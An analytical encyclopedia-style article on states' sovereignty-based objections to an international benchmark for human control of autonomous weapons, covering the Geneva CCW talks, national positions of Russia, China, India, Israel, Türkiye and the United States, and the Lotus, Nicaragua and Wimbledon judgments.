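# Sovereignty-based objections to international limits on human control of military AI

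## Autonomous weapons, human control and the Geneva talks

Sovereignty-based objections to international limits on human control of military AI are arguments that each state should decide for itself how its forces keep control of weapons that can select and attack targets on their own. Governments that make these arguments generally accept that humans must stay in control, but they resist a common standard by which other governments could judge whether that control is adequate. The dispute arose in talks that states have held in Geneva since 2014 under a treaty on conventional weapons.

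### What makes a weapon autonomous

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once a person has activated it, can select and attack a target without a human operator doing either. Diplomats call the lethal kind LAWS, short for lethal autonomous weapon systems. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of armed conflict, explains how these weapons work in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025). After a person switches the weapon on, its sensors measure such things as heat, movement, shape or radio signals, and it applies force when the readings match a "target profile", a generalised description such as the radar signature and speed of a type of military vehicle. The person has chosen the description, but which object matches it, and when, depends on what comes within range of the sensors.

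An autonomous weapon does not have to use AI. The ICRC counts mines as unsophisticated autonomous weapons, and it also includes some close-in systems that defend against incoming missiles. A drone that only steers itself does not qualify, and neither does a missile that locks on to a target someone has already picked. In the Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* (2026), the international lawyer Aurel Sari treats the capacity to select a target without human intervention as the core of the definition.

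Loitering munitions are a useful example because they fall on both sides of the line between human-controlled and autonomous weapons. Bode and Watts (2023), in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability*, describe them as expendable uncrewed aircraft that can hover over an area, detect a target and explode on impact. An early model, Israel Aerospace Industries' Harpy, targets air-defence radars. Radar crews normally leave their sets off until the last second to avoid detection, according to Forces News' *Loitering Munitions*, and a Harpy circling overhead can hit a radar as soon as its crew turns it on. The people who launch the Harpy choose the area and the kind of target, and the radar's signal then triggers the strike. Analysts often call the Harpy an autonomous weapon for this reason, although Bode and Watts note that it is unclear whether any military has fielded it in an autonomous mode.

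Manufacturers advertise most other loitering munitions as needing an operator's approval to strike. The operator watches through a data link, authorises the strike on a target the system has proposed, and can call it off if conditions change. Bode and Watts conclude that these munitions do not fit neatly into the category of autonomous weapons.

The definition that states agreed in Geneva in September 2026 covers a combination of weapons and other components that is "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with lethal results and without intervention by a human operator. According to a United Nations transcript, the chair of the talks said that a system's capability matters, not the purpose for which it was designed. On that reading, a loitering munition with an autonomous mode counts even if its makers expected an operator to approve every strike. The chair added that naming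 only a class of targets, and leaving the system to choose among them, does not exclude the system from the definition.

Decision-support software applies no force, and the ICRC leaves it outside the definition of an autonomous weapon. Such a program might sift surveillance data and give an officer a list of suggested targets, and the officer then decides whether to order an attack. The distinction can blur in a network of sensors and launchers. Sari points out in *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026) that the September wording, read literally, could cover components that are not weapons, simply because they can feed data to one.

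### Where human control comes in

Human control is the general idea that people determine and can limit what a weapon does. They can do this long before an attack, shortly before it, or during it.

Engineers and procurement officials exercise control through design and testing when they decide which sensor readings will count as a target and measure how often the system gets it wrong. Israel has cited this kind of control in Geneva. According to Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control*, Israeli delegates argued that a further requirement is unnecessary because appropriate human judgement already enters a weapon during design, testing and deployment.

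Commanders can also limit how long a weapon stays active, where it operates and what it can attack before a mission begins. Militaries already rely heavily on such limits. The ICRC reports that they generally use autonomous weapons only against objects such as incoming missiles, radars and warships, and mostly in places where there are no civilians or where barriers keep civilians out. Many of the systems also cannot move.

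Humans can also control a weapon by intervening while it is in use. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons now in service have a human supervisor who can do this. Military writers describe the human's role in terms of a "loop", and *Lethal autonomous weapon systems* (2026), from the Finnish Institute of International Affairs (FIIA), gives the usual definitions. A human in the loop must approve each use of lethal force. A human on the loop monitors the system and can intervene, while a human out of the loop cannot intervene after activation.

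These forms of control can partly substitute for one another, and much of the later argument is about how far. If an enemy jams the radio link to a loitering munition, its crew can no longer intervene, and any remaining control comes from the weapon's design and the limits the crew set at launch. Some governments consider that enough in the right circumstances, while others do not.

Having a human in the loop does not guarantee much control. The *Memorandum for delegates to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW)* (2013), by the British campaign group Article 36, gives the example of a person who presses a fire button every time a light comes on and knows nothing else about the attack. *Increasing Complexity* (2023), by the Dutch peace organisation PAX, compares older air-defence systems with newer weapons. Operators of the older systems have more control because they sit close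 to the weapon, understand the surroundings and can shut it down, and because the targets are simple to define, being projectiles in the sky. PAX sees greater difficulty in newer systems that move around, recognise more complex targets or operate in swarms.

### The duties of an attacker

International humanitarian law (IHL), the law of armed conflict, already regulates every attack, whatever the weapon. Three of its rules matter most here.

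- **Distinction.** Attackers must tell combatants and military objects apart from civilians and civilian objects, and may direct attacks only at the former. They must also spare soldiers who are wounded or surrendering.
- **Proportionality.** Attackers must not go ahead if the civilian harm they expect would be excessive compared with the military advantage they anticipate.
- **Precautions.** Attackers must take feasible steps to verify the target and to avoid or reduce harm to civilians, and must call off an attack if it turns out to be unlawful.

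An air-defence radar is a military object, so the Harpy, which homes in on its signal, has a fair chance of satisfying distinction. But the radar sends out the same signal whether it stands in an empty field or next to a hospital, so someone has to consider beforehand what else is in the area and whether that could change while the munition is circling. Proportionality is the hardest of the three to reduce to a machine setting. Article 36 observed in *Killer Robots* (2013) that there is no way of stating where the tipping point lies, and lawyers and state institutions already differ over what to put on each side of the balance.

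States agree that these duties fall on people and not on machines. One reason is that states and armed groups are abstract entities, as the ICRC points out, so the rules take effect only through what people decide and do. Some of the precautionary rules expressly address "those who plan or decide upon an attack". The other reason is accountability. Human Rights Watch argues that punishing a machine would achieve nothing, because it has no intentions and cannot suffer. The parties to the Geneva talks agreed in 2019 that human responsibility for decisions on the use of weapon systems "must be retained" (quoted in Work (2021), *Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities*).

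This is a real point of agreement, but it doesn't settle how much control a commander needs over a weapon. A commander can be legally responsible for a weapon while having very little control over it.

### The convention and its consensus rule

The Geneva talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 framework treaty with 128 parties. Its main text contains general provisions, and five protocols set rules on particular weapons, such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. Supporters of a treaty on autonomous weapons have mostly hoped for a sixth protocol.

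The parties decide by consensus, so a text passes only if no party formally objects. Løvold (2026) reports in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* that at the CCW's review conference in November 2026, a clear majority had backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028, but Russia's refusal to accept the word "negotiate" kept it out of the final decision. A party with milder doubts can let a text through and record its own reading of it, as Türkiye did in September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript, Türkiye stated that references to control and human judgement set no new legal standard beyond existing IHL. The procedure therefore already gives every state a good deal of protection against rules it dislikes, even without an argument about sovereignty.

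The parties first agreed to discuss autonomous weapons in 2013 and held three informal meetings of experts from 2014 to 2016. In 2016 they created a Group of Governmental Experts, which is open to all parties despite its name and first met in November 2017. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* lists four options that delegations had laid out by 2018: a legally binding instrument, a political declaration, further discussion of how humans and machines interact, or no new legal measures, on the view that IHL already covers the matter.

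In 2019 the parties endorsed eleven Guiding Principles. These affirm that IHL applies fully to autonomous weapons, that humans remain responsible for decisions on their use, and that human-machine interaction should ensure compliance with the law. The principles do not specify how much control is enough. According to Digital Watch, the expert group that year listed the type and degree of human-machine interaction among the matters it still had to clarify.

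The group could not agree on a substantive report in its 2020 round or on recommendations in 2021. In 2023 the parties gave it a new mandate to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature". This wording was a compromise that let delegations draft content without first deciding whether it would end up in a treaty, a declaration or something else. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, later told a preparatory meeting that the group had spent 30 days in formal session on the task, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. The group adopted its report on 4 September 2026.

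### "Meaningful" control and the idea of a benchmark

The best-known proposal for how much human control is enough came from outside the talks. Article 36 coined the phrase "meaningful human control over individual attacks", as its managing partner recalls in *Key elements of meaningful human control* (Moyes, 2016). The group's April 2013 paper shows what prompted the phrase. A British minister had told Parliament that the operation of weapons would always be under human control, but a 2011 Ministry of Defence doctrine note called it "only a small technical step" to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without recourse to higher human authority. The note described this as entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly assessed the principles of IHL.

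Both statements could be true if "human control" required little enough. Article 36 held that nobody envisages a weapon for which a human sets no parameters, so a promise of human control alone rules out almost nothing. The group therefore asked for three conditions: the operator and planners should have adequate information about the target, the surroundings and the likely effects; a person should start the attack by a positive action; and those who assess the information and carry out the attack should be accountable for what happens. These conditions had to apply to each individual attack, because one approval at the start of a long mission might cover many attacks that each need separate thought.

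The phrase "meaningful human control" spread quickly and lost some of its precision. UNIDIR, the UN's disarmament research institute, observed in *Considering how Meaningful Human Control might move the discussion forward* that people had begun to drop the words "over individual attacks", which left unclear whether the control was over a weapon, its targeting functions or each attack. Human Rights Watch counted at least nine states that referred to human control at the 2014 meeting of experts and at least 27 in 2015. The United States and Israel preferred the phrase "appropriate human judgment". In current debate, meaningful human control refers to the proposal that human control must reach a certain quality and that weapons used without it should be unlawful.

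If states adopted a requirement of that kind together, it would be an international benchmark, a shared standard by which other states could judge a given level of human control too low. Suppose two countries buy the same loitering munition. One has an operator approve every strike. The other sends the munition over a marked area for several hours with no radio link, relying on tests it ran beforehand. Both announce that their weapons are under human control. Other governments may criticise the second country, but without a benchmark they have no agreed measure to judge it by, and it can reply that it has met its own standard. A benchmark could still leave both countries free to organise control as they like, provided the result meets a common minimum.

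Russia and Austria spoke almost one after the other at the preparatory meeting in September 2026, a few days after the expert group had adopted its report, according to the United Nations transcript. Russia called human control an important element in complying with international humanitarian law and said that states should decide on its specific forms and methods. Austria agreed that humans must always remain in control, and warned against "a myriad of national approaches and interpretations" that could undermine the law. Neither delegation disputed the need for human control, but they disagreed about who decides whether it is sufficient.

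## The argument as governments make it

Russia has made the argument in nearly the same words since at least 2021, so its papers are the best place to study it. They refer to the "discretion" of states and do not use the word "sovereignty". The scholar Gerald Mako described this as "sovereign discretion" in the Lieber Institute's *No New Rules Needed* (2026). His reading is reasonable, but it is an inference, because a state can want discretion over some things without claiming to be the only judge of its own conduct.

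### Russia's formula

Russia's working paper for the Geneva talks, *Considerations for the report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2021), commits the country to keeping human control over lethal autonomous weapons, however advanced they become. But it says that states should decide the "specific forms and methods" of that control, and that operating a weapon directly is not the only way to control it. The paper also opposes a binding treaty and a moratorium, and calls it premature even to negotiate rules of conduct.

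Three years later the UN Secretary-General asked governments for their views on autonomous weapons. The Russian Federation repeated the formula and added eight means by which a state can exercise control:

- making the system more reliable and more tolerant of faults
- limiting the types of target
- limiting how long, where and on what scale the system operates
- intervening in time and deactivating the system
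- testing it in a real operating environment
- letting only people who have mastered the procedures manage it
- controlling the production of its parts and of the whole product
- controlling how parts and products are sorted and disposed of

Of the forms of control Russia lists, only intervention and deactivation require anyone to act during an attack. The limits on targets, time and area are the kind a commander sets before launch, and supporters of meaningful human control want those too. Much of the rest is good practice for any weapon, including an artillery shell. Russia wrote that control "can" take these forms but did not say how many a state must combine, so a government could read the list as satisfied by a well-made and well-tested weapon that nobody can call back.

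Russia did, however, include something close to a common requirement. It wrote that the control system of an autonomous weapon should allow "a human operator or the upper-level control system" to change how the weapon operates or shut it down. The "or" seems to leave room for another machine to do this. To reduce risk, Russia also recommended that an operator monitor the weapon continuously and be able to end its mission by command. Russia therefore has views about how a weapon should be controlled, but it doesn't want other governments to hold a state to them.

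Russia's preferred definition would also exclude many weapons from the discussion. It covers only unmanned systems "other than ordnance" that work without any involvement of an operator. If "ordnance" includes loitering munitions, even the radar-hunting Harpy falls outside the definition.

In 2025 Russia extended the formula from autonomous weapons to all "weapons systems and military equipment with AI technologies", keeping the same eight means of control. In September 2026 it told the committee preparing the CCW's review conference that its position "remains unchanged", according to the United Nations transcript. A few days earlier it had joined the consensus on an expert report that calls for control and human judgement.

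Russia rejects "meaningful human control" on the grounds that the concept has no general relation to law and politicises the discussion. By 2025 it also objected to "context-appropriate human control and judgement", which is essentially the compromise wording in the Geneva drafts, and to "predictability, reliability, traceability, explainability". Reliability is the first of Russia's own eight means of control, so Russia presumably objects to it only as a test that others could apply.

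Russia does not explain in detail how the terms would politicise anything, but it gives some indication in its papers, where it warns against sorting weapons into "bad" and "good" ones according to the political preferences of a group of states. At an online meeting of the expert group in May 2025, Russia also called the compromise wording subjective and open to different interpretations (Varella, 2025, *Report on the virtual informal consultation of the GGE on LAWS*).

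Suppose a treaty required "meaningful" human control, and two rival states fielded loitering munitions that performed equally well. Someone would have to decide whether each state's control was meaningful, and the word gives little guidance. The state with more allies could expect a more favorable judgment. A state that expects to be in the minority therefore has a reason to keep the term out of the law, even if it controls its weapons well.

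But vagueness alone can't justify the objection. The law of armed conflict forbids "excessive" civilian harm and requires "feasible" precautions, and Russia accepts both rules even though people still argue about what those words mean. Russia presumably sees a difference because states agreed to those words in a treaty and have not agreed to "meaningful". If so, the complaint about vagueness depends on a more basic claim about consent.

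### Four premises and a missing one

No government has set the argument out step by step. Assembled from what several of them have said, it runs as follows:

1. Only rules that a state has accepted can bind it.
2. Existing law, together with each state's own review of its weapons, is enough.
3. No common standard of human control fits every weapon and every military doctrine.
4. Limits set from outside would harm legitimate defence.

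Therefore, each state should set its own standard of human control.

Governments mostly imply the claim about consent. Russia does so when it insists on deciding by consensus and complains about concepts "promoted by individual States", and Türkiye did so when it said in September 2026 that the agreed text set no new legal standard. Russia argues explicitly in its 2021 paper that existing law is enough, and it adds that states already regulate legal weapons reviews well at national level.

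Other governments have stated the remaining two premises more clearly than Russia has. The United Arab Emirates asked the drafters in September 2026 to avoid a single model of control for all circumstances, according to the transcript in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026). China warned in its *Working paper on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2022) that general prohibitions or restrictions could undermine countries' "legitimate defense capabilities".

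A defender of the sovereignty objection could argue that a government is responsible for protecting its population and knows its own weapons, terrain and enemies better than foreign diplomats in Geneva do. It has already accepted rules about whom it may attack and how much civilian harm it may cause, and it answers for breaking them. If the diplomats set the required level of human control too high, the state's own soldiers and civilians suffer the consequences. The defender could conclude that the state should decide how to keep control, as long as it obeys the law it has accepted.

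This is a respectable argument, but the premises support less than the conclusion claims.

If a state can be bound only by rules it has accepted, it may stay out of an international benchmark, but it doesn't follow that it should. A new CCW protocol would bind only the states that joined it, so adopting a benchmark that way would respect consent completely. The need for consent also doesn't stop other states from agreeing on a standard among themselves and criticising outsiders who fall short of it.

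A benchmark is unnecessary if existing law is enough. But it is hard to see how the law is sufficient on this point unless it settles how much human control a given attack needs. If it does, there is already an international standard, and other governments may judge by it.

The best version of the argument is probably that international law prescribes results and lets each state decide how its forces will comply with the rules on attack. This position is coherent, but it concedes that other governments may judge the results. The practical difficulty is that many of those results become visible only after an attack, while a standard of human control could apply beforehand.

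**No common standard.** This premise rules out requiring one method for all weapons, such as operator approval of every strike, but not a minimum standard that lets states choose the method. To rule that out too, a government would have to argue that even a general minimum could not fit all weapons, and Russia does not argue this in its papers.

**Defence.** Harm to legitimate defence is a good reason to refuse a particular limit if the harm outweighs the protection the limit provides, but it can't justify refusing all limits, because calling defence "legitimate" already assumes that some limits apply.

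Even if all four premises are true, they do not establish that each state sets its own *standard* of control. Choosing how to control a weapon is different from deciding whether the control is good enough. A builder may choose the materials for a house and still have to satisfy an inspector. Russia's formula mentions only forms and methods, which concern how a weapon is controlled. The conclusion requires a further premise, that the state using a weapon is the final judge of its own control. This is the most contestable claim in the argument, and Russia never defends it openly.

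### A strong form and a weak form

The objection has a strong and a weak version. In the strong version, there should be no outside standard, and each state chooses its own methods and is the only judge of whether they suffice. This requires the missing premise that the state is the final judge, and the claim that not even a general minimum standard would fit every state. In the weak version, states share a principle, for example that humans must keep control and that every attack must comply with international humanitarian law, and each state applies it in its own way.

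The weak form rests only on the observation that methods of control vary, which hardly anyone in Geneva disputes. Varella lists Australia, Brazil, France and Germany among the countries that said in May 2025 that direct control is not always necessary, and the ICRC took a similar view. Some of these firmly support new rules. A government that defends the strong form by pointing out how much weapons differ is therefore relying on a point that its opponents accept and that supports only the weak form.

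The difference between the weak form and an international benchmark depends on how specific the shared principle is. "Humans must keep control" is so vague that almost any weapon satisfies it. If the principle also specified what people must know about the target area, or what they must be able to do if circumstances change, another state could argue that control in a particular case was too low. The weak form would then be nearly the same as a minimum standard.

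Russia's formula, read by itself, fits the weak form of the argument. But Russia also rejects every term anyone might use to measure control, which moves its position towards the strong form.

### China and India

China differs from Russia in wanting a new legal ban. In its 2022 paper China proposed to divide autonomous weapons into unacceptable and acceptable ones, and to prohibit the unacceptable ones in a legal instrument modelled on the CCW's protocol on blinding lasers. An unacceptable weapon has five characteristics:

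- it is lethal
- no human intervenes or exercises control during the entire task
- nobody can stop it once it has started
- it kills and maims regardless of conditions, scenarios and targets
- it learns by itself and expands its capabilities beyond human expectations

The Lieber Institute's *Human Oversight with Chinese Characteristics* points out that a weapon must meet every one of the criteria to be banned, so an ordinary off switch would be enough to exempt it. A weapon that kills regardless of its target would be indiscriminate, which existing law already forbids. The proposal therefore adds very little to what states must do now, although it does accept that states can jointly set a limit.

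China wrote that acceptable weapons must be "always under human control" and that humans must be able to suspend them at any time. But it also wrote that countries should decide on their own measures and means of implementation "based on their own national situation". This is the weak form of the objection, which accepts a shared principle but lets each country decide how to apply it.

In September 2026 China went further on one point, the draft's call for a responsible chain of command in which a human assesses the legal obligations. According to the United Nations transcript, China's delegate replied that countries understand "responsible" differently, that legal obligations are "internal affairs", and that "we cannot have a uniform standard in this regard". Speech-recognition software produced the transcript, and the delegate was apparently speaking through an interpreter, so the quoted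 wording may not be exact. This is the plainest sovereignty language from any of the governments considered here, and it comes close to supplying the missing premise, because if legal obligations are internal affairs, other states have no business judging how well a government meets them.

Yet in the same speech China asked for human control to be a core element of the text, and it supported restoring the phrase "human judgment and control", which many supporters of regulation preferred. But it wanted to delete limits on duration, area and scale from the list of measures, keeping only limits on types of target. It also wanted deactivation features "as needed", a looser demand than its 2022 condition that humans be able to suspend an acceptable weapon at any time.

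China's view of common standards may also have changed. According to Ray's *Playing the long game on autonomous weapons*, China's April 2018 position paper called for a "uniform standard" for national reviews of such weapons. By late 2025, China was emphasizing states themselves, and its *Working paper* (2025) put "strengthening national responsibilities" first among its proposals for the convention.

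India holds the weak form more consistently. Its *Emerging Technologies in the area of Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) describes human judgement and oversight as essential, but says they may take various forms at various stages of a weapon's life. India supports prohibiting the use of fully autonomous weapons that cannot comply with IHL. It would regulate the rest, with each state implementing the regulations "in accordance with national policies and requirements". Safeguards such as fail-safe mechanisms, automatic deactivation and operator training would be voluntary.

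India proposes a narrow scope that would exclude weapons already in use with a human in or on the loop and cover only systems designed for use against people. Much military practice would therefore fall outside the common rule, regardless of how much discretion states had in applying it.

India and Russia made much the same complaint about the compromise wording but drew different conclusions. In a statement to the expert group in September 2025, India (2025) noted that the group had accepted "human judgement" in 2019 and "control" in 2023, separately, and worried that joining them under the label "context-appropriate" would lead to varied interpretations. Russia concluded that the term should stay out, whereas India said that it was "not entirely opposed" and that the group "must evolve a common interpretation of this term" if it wanted to use it. In India's reading, decisions at the design,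 programming and mission-planning stages could satisfy the requirement, with no continuous human involvement.

India's motives differ from Russia's too. In 2020, Ray attributed its stance to difficult borders and maritime threats, hopes for its AI industry, and a long-standing wariness of international regimes that limit its ability to secure itself. India similarly insists that nuclear disarmament be non-discriminatory. On this account, India fears that countries with advanced technology will write rules that preserve their lead. NDTV reported that in June 2026 an Indian representative told a UN session that talks on autonomous weapons should respect national jurisdictions while still allowing states to identify and manage risks. Three months later, at the preparatory committee, India spoke of states with "different security realities" and proposed that they compare how they implement the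 agreed elements at home. These comparisons would let other governments see some of a state's choices but would not entitle them to reject those choices.

### Israel's objection to a new legal rule

Israel reaches a similar practical position with a different argument. It told the Secretary-General in 2024 that no requirement in international law refers to "human control" in the use of weapons. It distinguished the primary rules of IHL, such as those on targeting, from concepts that may help people follow them, such as control, predictability and reliability. In Israel's view, treating these concepts as rules would cause legal and practical problems.

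Israel's objection concerns what the law contains, not which government should decide. If an authoritative ruling found a duty of human control in existing international humanitarian law, this objection would lose its main support, but Russia could still say that each state should choose the forms and methods of control.

At the expert group's last session in September 2026, Israel applied the point to the draft's list of control measures, which included limits on a weapon's targets, duration and area of operation. According to the United Nations transcript, Israel called such measures practical tools and asked for the list to be introduced with the words "can include, where appropriate". It also wanted the text to focus on the legal outcome rather than the decision-making process. This is the version of the sufficiency premise in which the law fixes results and leaves the means open. Israel's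 wording would leave states about as much freedom as Russia's.

Other governments accept Israel's legal point but draw a different conclusion. The *Overview of submissions to the UNSG report on lethal autonomous weapons* (2024) by Automated Decision Research, a monitoring project of the Stop Killer Robots campaign, records Australia's view that IHL contains no express requirement of human control. Australia repeated this at the May 2025 meeting but still supported the compromise wording. The United Kingdom also conceded the point, but argued that human control is essential for complying with existing rules. Austria answered that it is states' job to make new law for new technology, citing the treaty on cluster munitions as an example.

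Austria's answer seems right as far as it goes. The absence of a duty from present law is no reason not to add it, unless one also believes that present law is sufficient. Most governments that expressed a view in 2024 did not treat this absence as a reason to stop. Automated Decision Research counted 36 of 58 submissions from states and intergovernmental groups in favour of a standard of human control.

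### Does the United States make the same argument?

The United States joined Russia and Israel in opposing the compromise wording in May 2025, but its stated reason was almost the opposite of a sovereignty claim. It said that states interpret "human control" and related terms differently, and that combining judgement and control in a single standard would leave even more room for different readings. It argued that the group should instead spell out what IHL requires and which measures help to implement it. The US delegation said that only this would promote a unified understanding of the law, unlike an approach that "varies in its implementation depending on the state and its policies" (quoted in Varella).

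Russia wants each state to decide on the forms of control, but the United States objected to a label because each state would decide what it meant. On its face, the US complaint is that states would have too much discretion.

The United States has also offered a common text, the *Draft Articles on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, which had eleven sponsors by 2025, including Australia, Japan, Poland and the United Kingdom, according to Reaching Critical Will's *Documents from the 2025 CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2025). The United States told the Secretary-General in 2024 that, under the draft, states must not design autonomous weapons to target civilians, to cause invariably excessive civilian harm, or to conduct attacks for which commanders and operators would not be responsible. Combatants who rely on a weapon's autonomous functions must do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether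 they have done so may depend on how well the function should perform, what alternatives they have and how urgent the situation is.

Much of this restates existing law, but the part about diligence, which has no counterpart in Russia's formula, could work as a modest benchmark. One government could fault another for relying on a poorly performing system when its forces had time and better options.

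There are two reasons not to place the United States wholly on the other side. First, its own preferred standard relies on the premise that no common standard fits. A Pentagon directive requires these weapons to be designed to allow forces "appropriate levels of human judgment" in using them, and the United States explains that "appropriate" is flexible because no level of judgement is right for every context. The word is surely as open to national interpretation as "context-appropriate". Second, the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained* (2026) describes a recurring US argument that fixed standards could weaken a force against adversaries who observe none, which is a version of the premise about defence.

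The American case against the word "control" still deserves attention, because it doesn't depend on either premise. An operator who reflexively approves every strike a machine recommends has a lot of control over the weapon but exercises hardly any judgement. Conversely, a US Air Force system takes over an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and returns it to the pilot afterwards. The pilot has less control for a few seconds, but the aircraft does what the pilot would have wanted. Under a standard that counted only control, the first arrangement could pass and the second could fail. This is an argument for a better standard, and a supporter of an international benchmark could accept it.

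By September 2026 the United States and its fellow objectors were taking different positions in the drafting. Israel wanted the control measures to be optional, but the United States listed three as always necessary under the IHL rules on attack: using the weapon within a responsible chain of command, assessing its anticipated effects, and taking measures to limit civilian harm. In its view, feasibility could affect how thoroughly a force carried out these measures, but not whether it did so. The US delegation even objected that one passage was too weak because it described limiting a weapon's effects as something people *can* do, although the law requires it.

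The United States had proposed replacing "human control" with "good faith human judgement and care". Pakistan welcomed the US suggestion that people should give effect to their judgements through direct or indirect control, but questioned what this would require. If diligence were enough, Pakistan's delegate argued, a careful commander would have met the obligation "whatever the system was capable of doing". Pakistan also wanted the commander to be able to act on a judgement, which places a condition on the weapon as well as on the person using it.

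## The claim that states are bound only by rules they accept

The sovereignty objection starts from the premise that a state is bound only by rules it has accepted. Most international lawyers would accept something close to this, because there is no world legislature and states make most international law by agreement. A government that wants discretion over human control of military AI can also cite two famous court decisions.

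### The *Lotus* and *Nicaragua* judgments

On 2 August 1926, the French steamer *Lotus* collided with a Turkish collier in the Aegean. The collier sank and eight Turkish nationals died. When the *Lotus* reached Constantinople, the Turkish authorities arrested the French officer who had been on watch, and a criminal court sentenced him to eighty days in prison. France protested, and the two governments took the dispute to the Permanent Court of International Justice, the predecessor of the International Court of Justice.

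France argued that Turkey could prosecute only if a rule of international law gave it jurisdiction. Turkey replied that it could prosecute as long as no rule prohibited it. In 1927 the Court agreed with Turkey. It reasoned that the rules that bind states come from their own free will, so "restrictions upon the independence of States" cannot be presumed.

Lawyers call this the *Lotus* principle, and it puts the burden of proof on the critic. If a government sends a loitering munition over a marked area for several hours with no radio link, anyone who objects has to name a rule that forbids this. The government does not need a rule that allows it, and objecting that there is too little human control is not enough unless some rule requires more.

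In *Nicaragua v. United States* (1986), the United States cited Nicaragua's military build-up, which it considered excessive, as proof of aggressive intent. The International Court of Justice declined to assess the build-up, holding that international law has no rules limiting a sovereign state's level of armaments "other than such rules as may be accepted by the State concerned". A defender of national discretion could argue that if limits on how many weapons a state owns require its consent, it would be odd if limits on how it controls them did not.

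Both passages support the claim less than they seem to. In *Lotus* the Court said that states express their will in conventions or in "usages generally accepted as expressing principles of law". Those usages are customary international law, the rules that arise from general practice that states accept as law, and they can bind a state that has never signed a treaty. The *Nicaragua* passage likewise refers to rules accepted "by treaty or otherwise", and it concerns the size of an arsenal, not its use. *A Guide to International Disarmament Law* adds that the UN Security Council can impose disarmament on a state against its wishes, because the state accepted the Council's authority in general terms when it joined the UN.

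Governments cited both passages before the International Court of Justice (1996) when the UN General Assembly asked it whether international law ever permits the threat or use of nuclear weapons. Some objected to the word "permitted", since on the *Lotus* view a state needs no permission. Others replied that *Lotus* had little to do with nuclear weapons and that the *Nicaragua* passage was about possessing arms, not using them. The Court did not settle the argument. It made little difference who had the burden of proof, because the nuclear powers before the Court had accepted, or at least had not disputed, that humanitarian law restricted them.

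In the Geneva talks, Russia, China, India, Israel and the United States all accept that international humanitarian law governs attacks with autonomous weapons. The presumption that states are free to do what the law does not prohibit therefore helps them only where existing law leaves a gap, and the parties disagree about how big that gap is.

The Court also held that the fundamental rules of humanitarian law apply to all states "whether or not they have ratified the conventions that contain them". So the premise is false if "accepted" means "signed". A country that became independent last year may not attack civilians, although it had no part in making that rule. A defender can keep the premise by counting general practice as a kind of acceptance, but then a state can acquire obligations it never explicitly agreed to, and governments that care about consent take precautions against this.

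### What Türkiye put on record

On 4 September 2026, a few hours before the expert group adopted its report, Türkiye's delegate read out the country's conditions for joining the consensus. The conditions, recorded in the United Nations transcript, allowed Türkiye to accept the text while ruling out nearly every way it could become binding on the country.

Türkiye said that the agreed elements do not create legal obligations or change existing ones, and that they leave open what kind of instrument might follow. The word "must" appears in at least six paragraphs, and Türkiye reads each use as a description of existing obligations that applies to a state only "to the extent of that state's own obligations". Türkiye is not a party to Additional Protocol I, the 1977 treaty that codifies much of the law on attacks. On its reading, if a sentence in the report repeats something that only the Protocol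 requires, that sentence applies only to the Protocol's parties. Türkiye applied the same reading to the paragraph on legal reviews of weapons.

The remaining way a rule could become binding was through customary law. When governments declare that every state must do something, lawyers may later cite the declaration as evidence that states regard the requirement as law. Türkiye therefore added that it was not acknowledging any of these formulations as settled customary law, and that it was joining consensus on the text as a "technical reference".

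Türkiye also said that the report's passages on control should not be read as requiring constant direct control at every phase of a weapon's use. It said they should leave room for autonomous functions, including self-protection and navigation, within mission parameters that a person has authorised beforehand. It added that the report should not be read as obliging states to share source code or training data.

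If states are bound only by rules they accept, a state that agrees to a text may say what it is agreeing to. It would be unfair to hold Türkiye later to an obligation it had disclaimed. If every party read "must" as Türkiye does, the report would add no obligations for any of them, but Türkiye did not claim otherwise.

In the same statement, Türkiye also recalled its long-held view that the work done in Geneva should not become "a step towards" a binding treaty or the foundation of one. This asks other states not to make a treaty out of work they did together, which Türkiye doesn't need in order to protect itself. It could refuse to sign the treaty, and the disclaimers it had just read out would keep the report from being used against it in the meantime.

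### Refusing to join and refusing to negotiate

A treaty benchmark would bind only the states that joined it, so a government can cite the consent principle as a reason to stay out, but not as a reason to stop the negotiation.

It is hard to argue that joining a treaty would be a loss of sovereignty. The Permanent Court of International Justice addressed this idea in its first contentious judgment, the *Wimbledon* case of 1923. The Treaty of Versailles required Germany to keep the Kiel Canal open to the ships of all nations at peace with it. In March 1921 Germany turned away the steamship *Wimbledon*, which was carrying munitions, because it wanted to stay neutral in the war between Poland and Russia. The Court rejected the argument that Germany could not have signed away its rights as a neutral because they were an essential part of its sovereignty. It held that a treaty restricts how a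 state exercises its sovereign rights, but that the ability to make such commitments is itself "an attribute of State sovereignty".

Germany had signed the Treaty of Versailles as a defeated power, so its consent was rather weak. A country that joined a protocol on autonomous weapons would be choosing much more freely. The judges also accepted that a clause limiting sovereign rights should be read narrowly when its meaning is in doubt, as long as the narrow reading does not contradict its plain terms. Türkiye could cite this to support its reading of "must".

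The *Lotus* judgment, the most famous in favour of state freedom, does not support a state that opposes negotiation either, because it treats a treaty as the ordinary remedy when that freedom causes difficulties. The Permanent Court of International Justice found that international law left states wide discretion over criminal jurisdiction. It then observed that this discretion had produced a great variety of national rules, that the variety caused difficulties, and that efforts were under way to draft conventions limiting the discretion. Austria raised the same concern about military AI in 2026, when it warned of a "myriad of national approaches".

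A government that blocks talks in the CCW still has a procedural defence. Every party to that convention agreed to decide by consensus, so a state that withholds its agreement is using a right the others gave it. That right applies only within the CCW, and the other parties are equally entitled to negotiate elsewhere.

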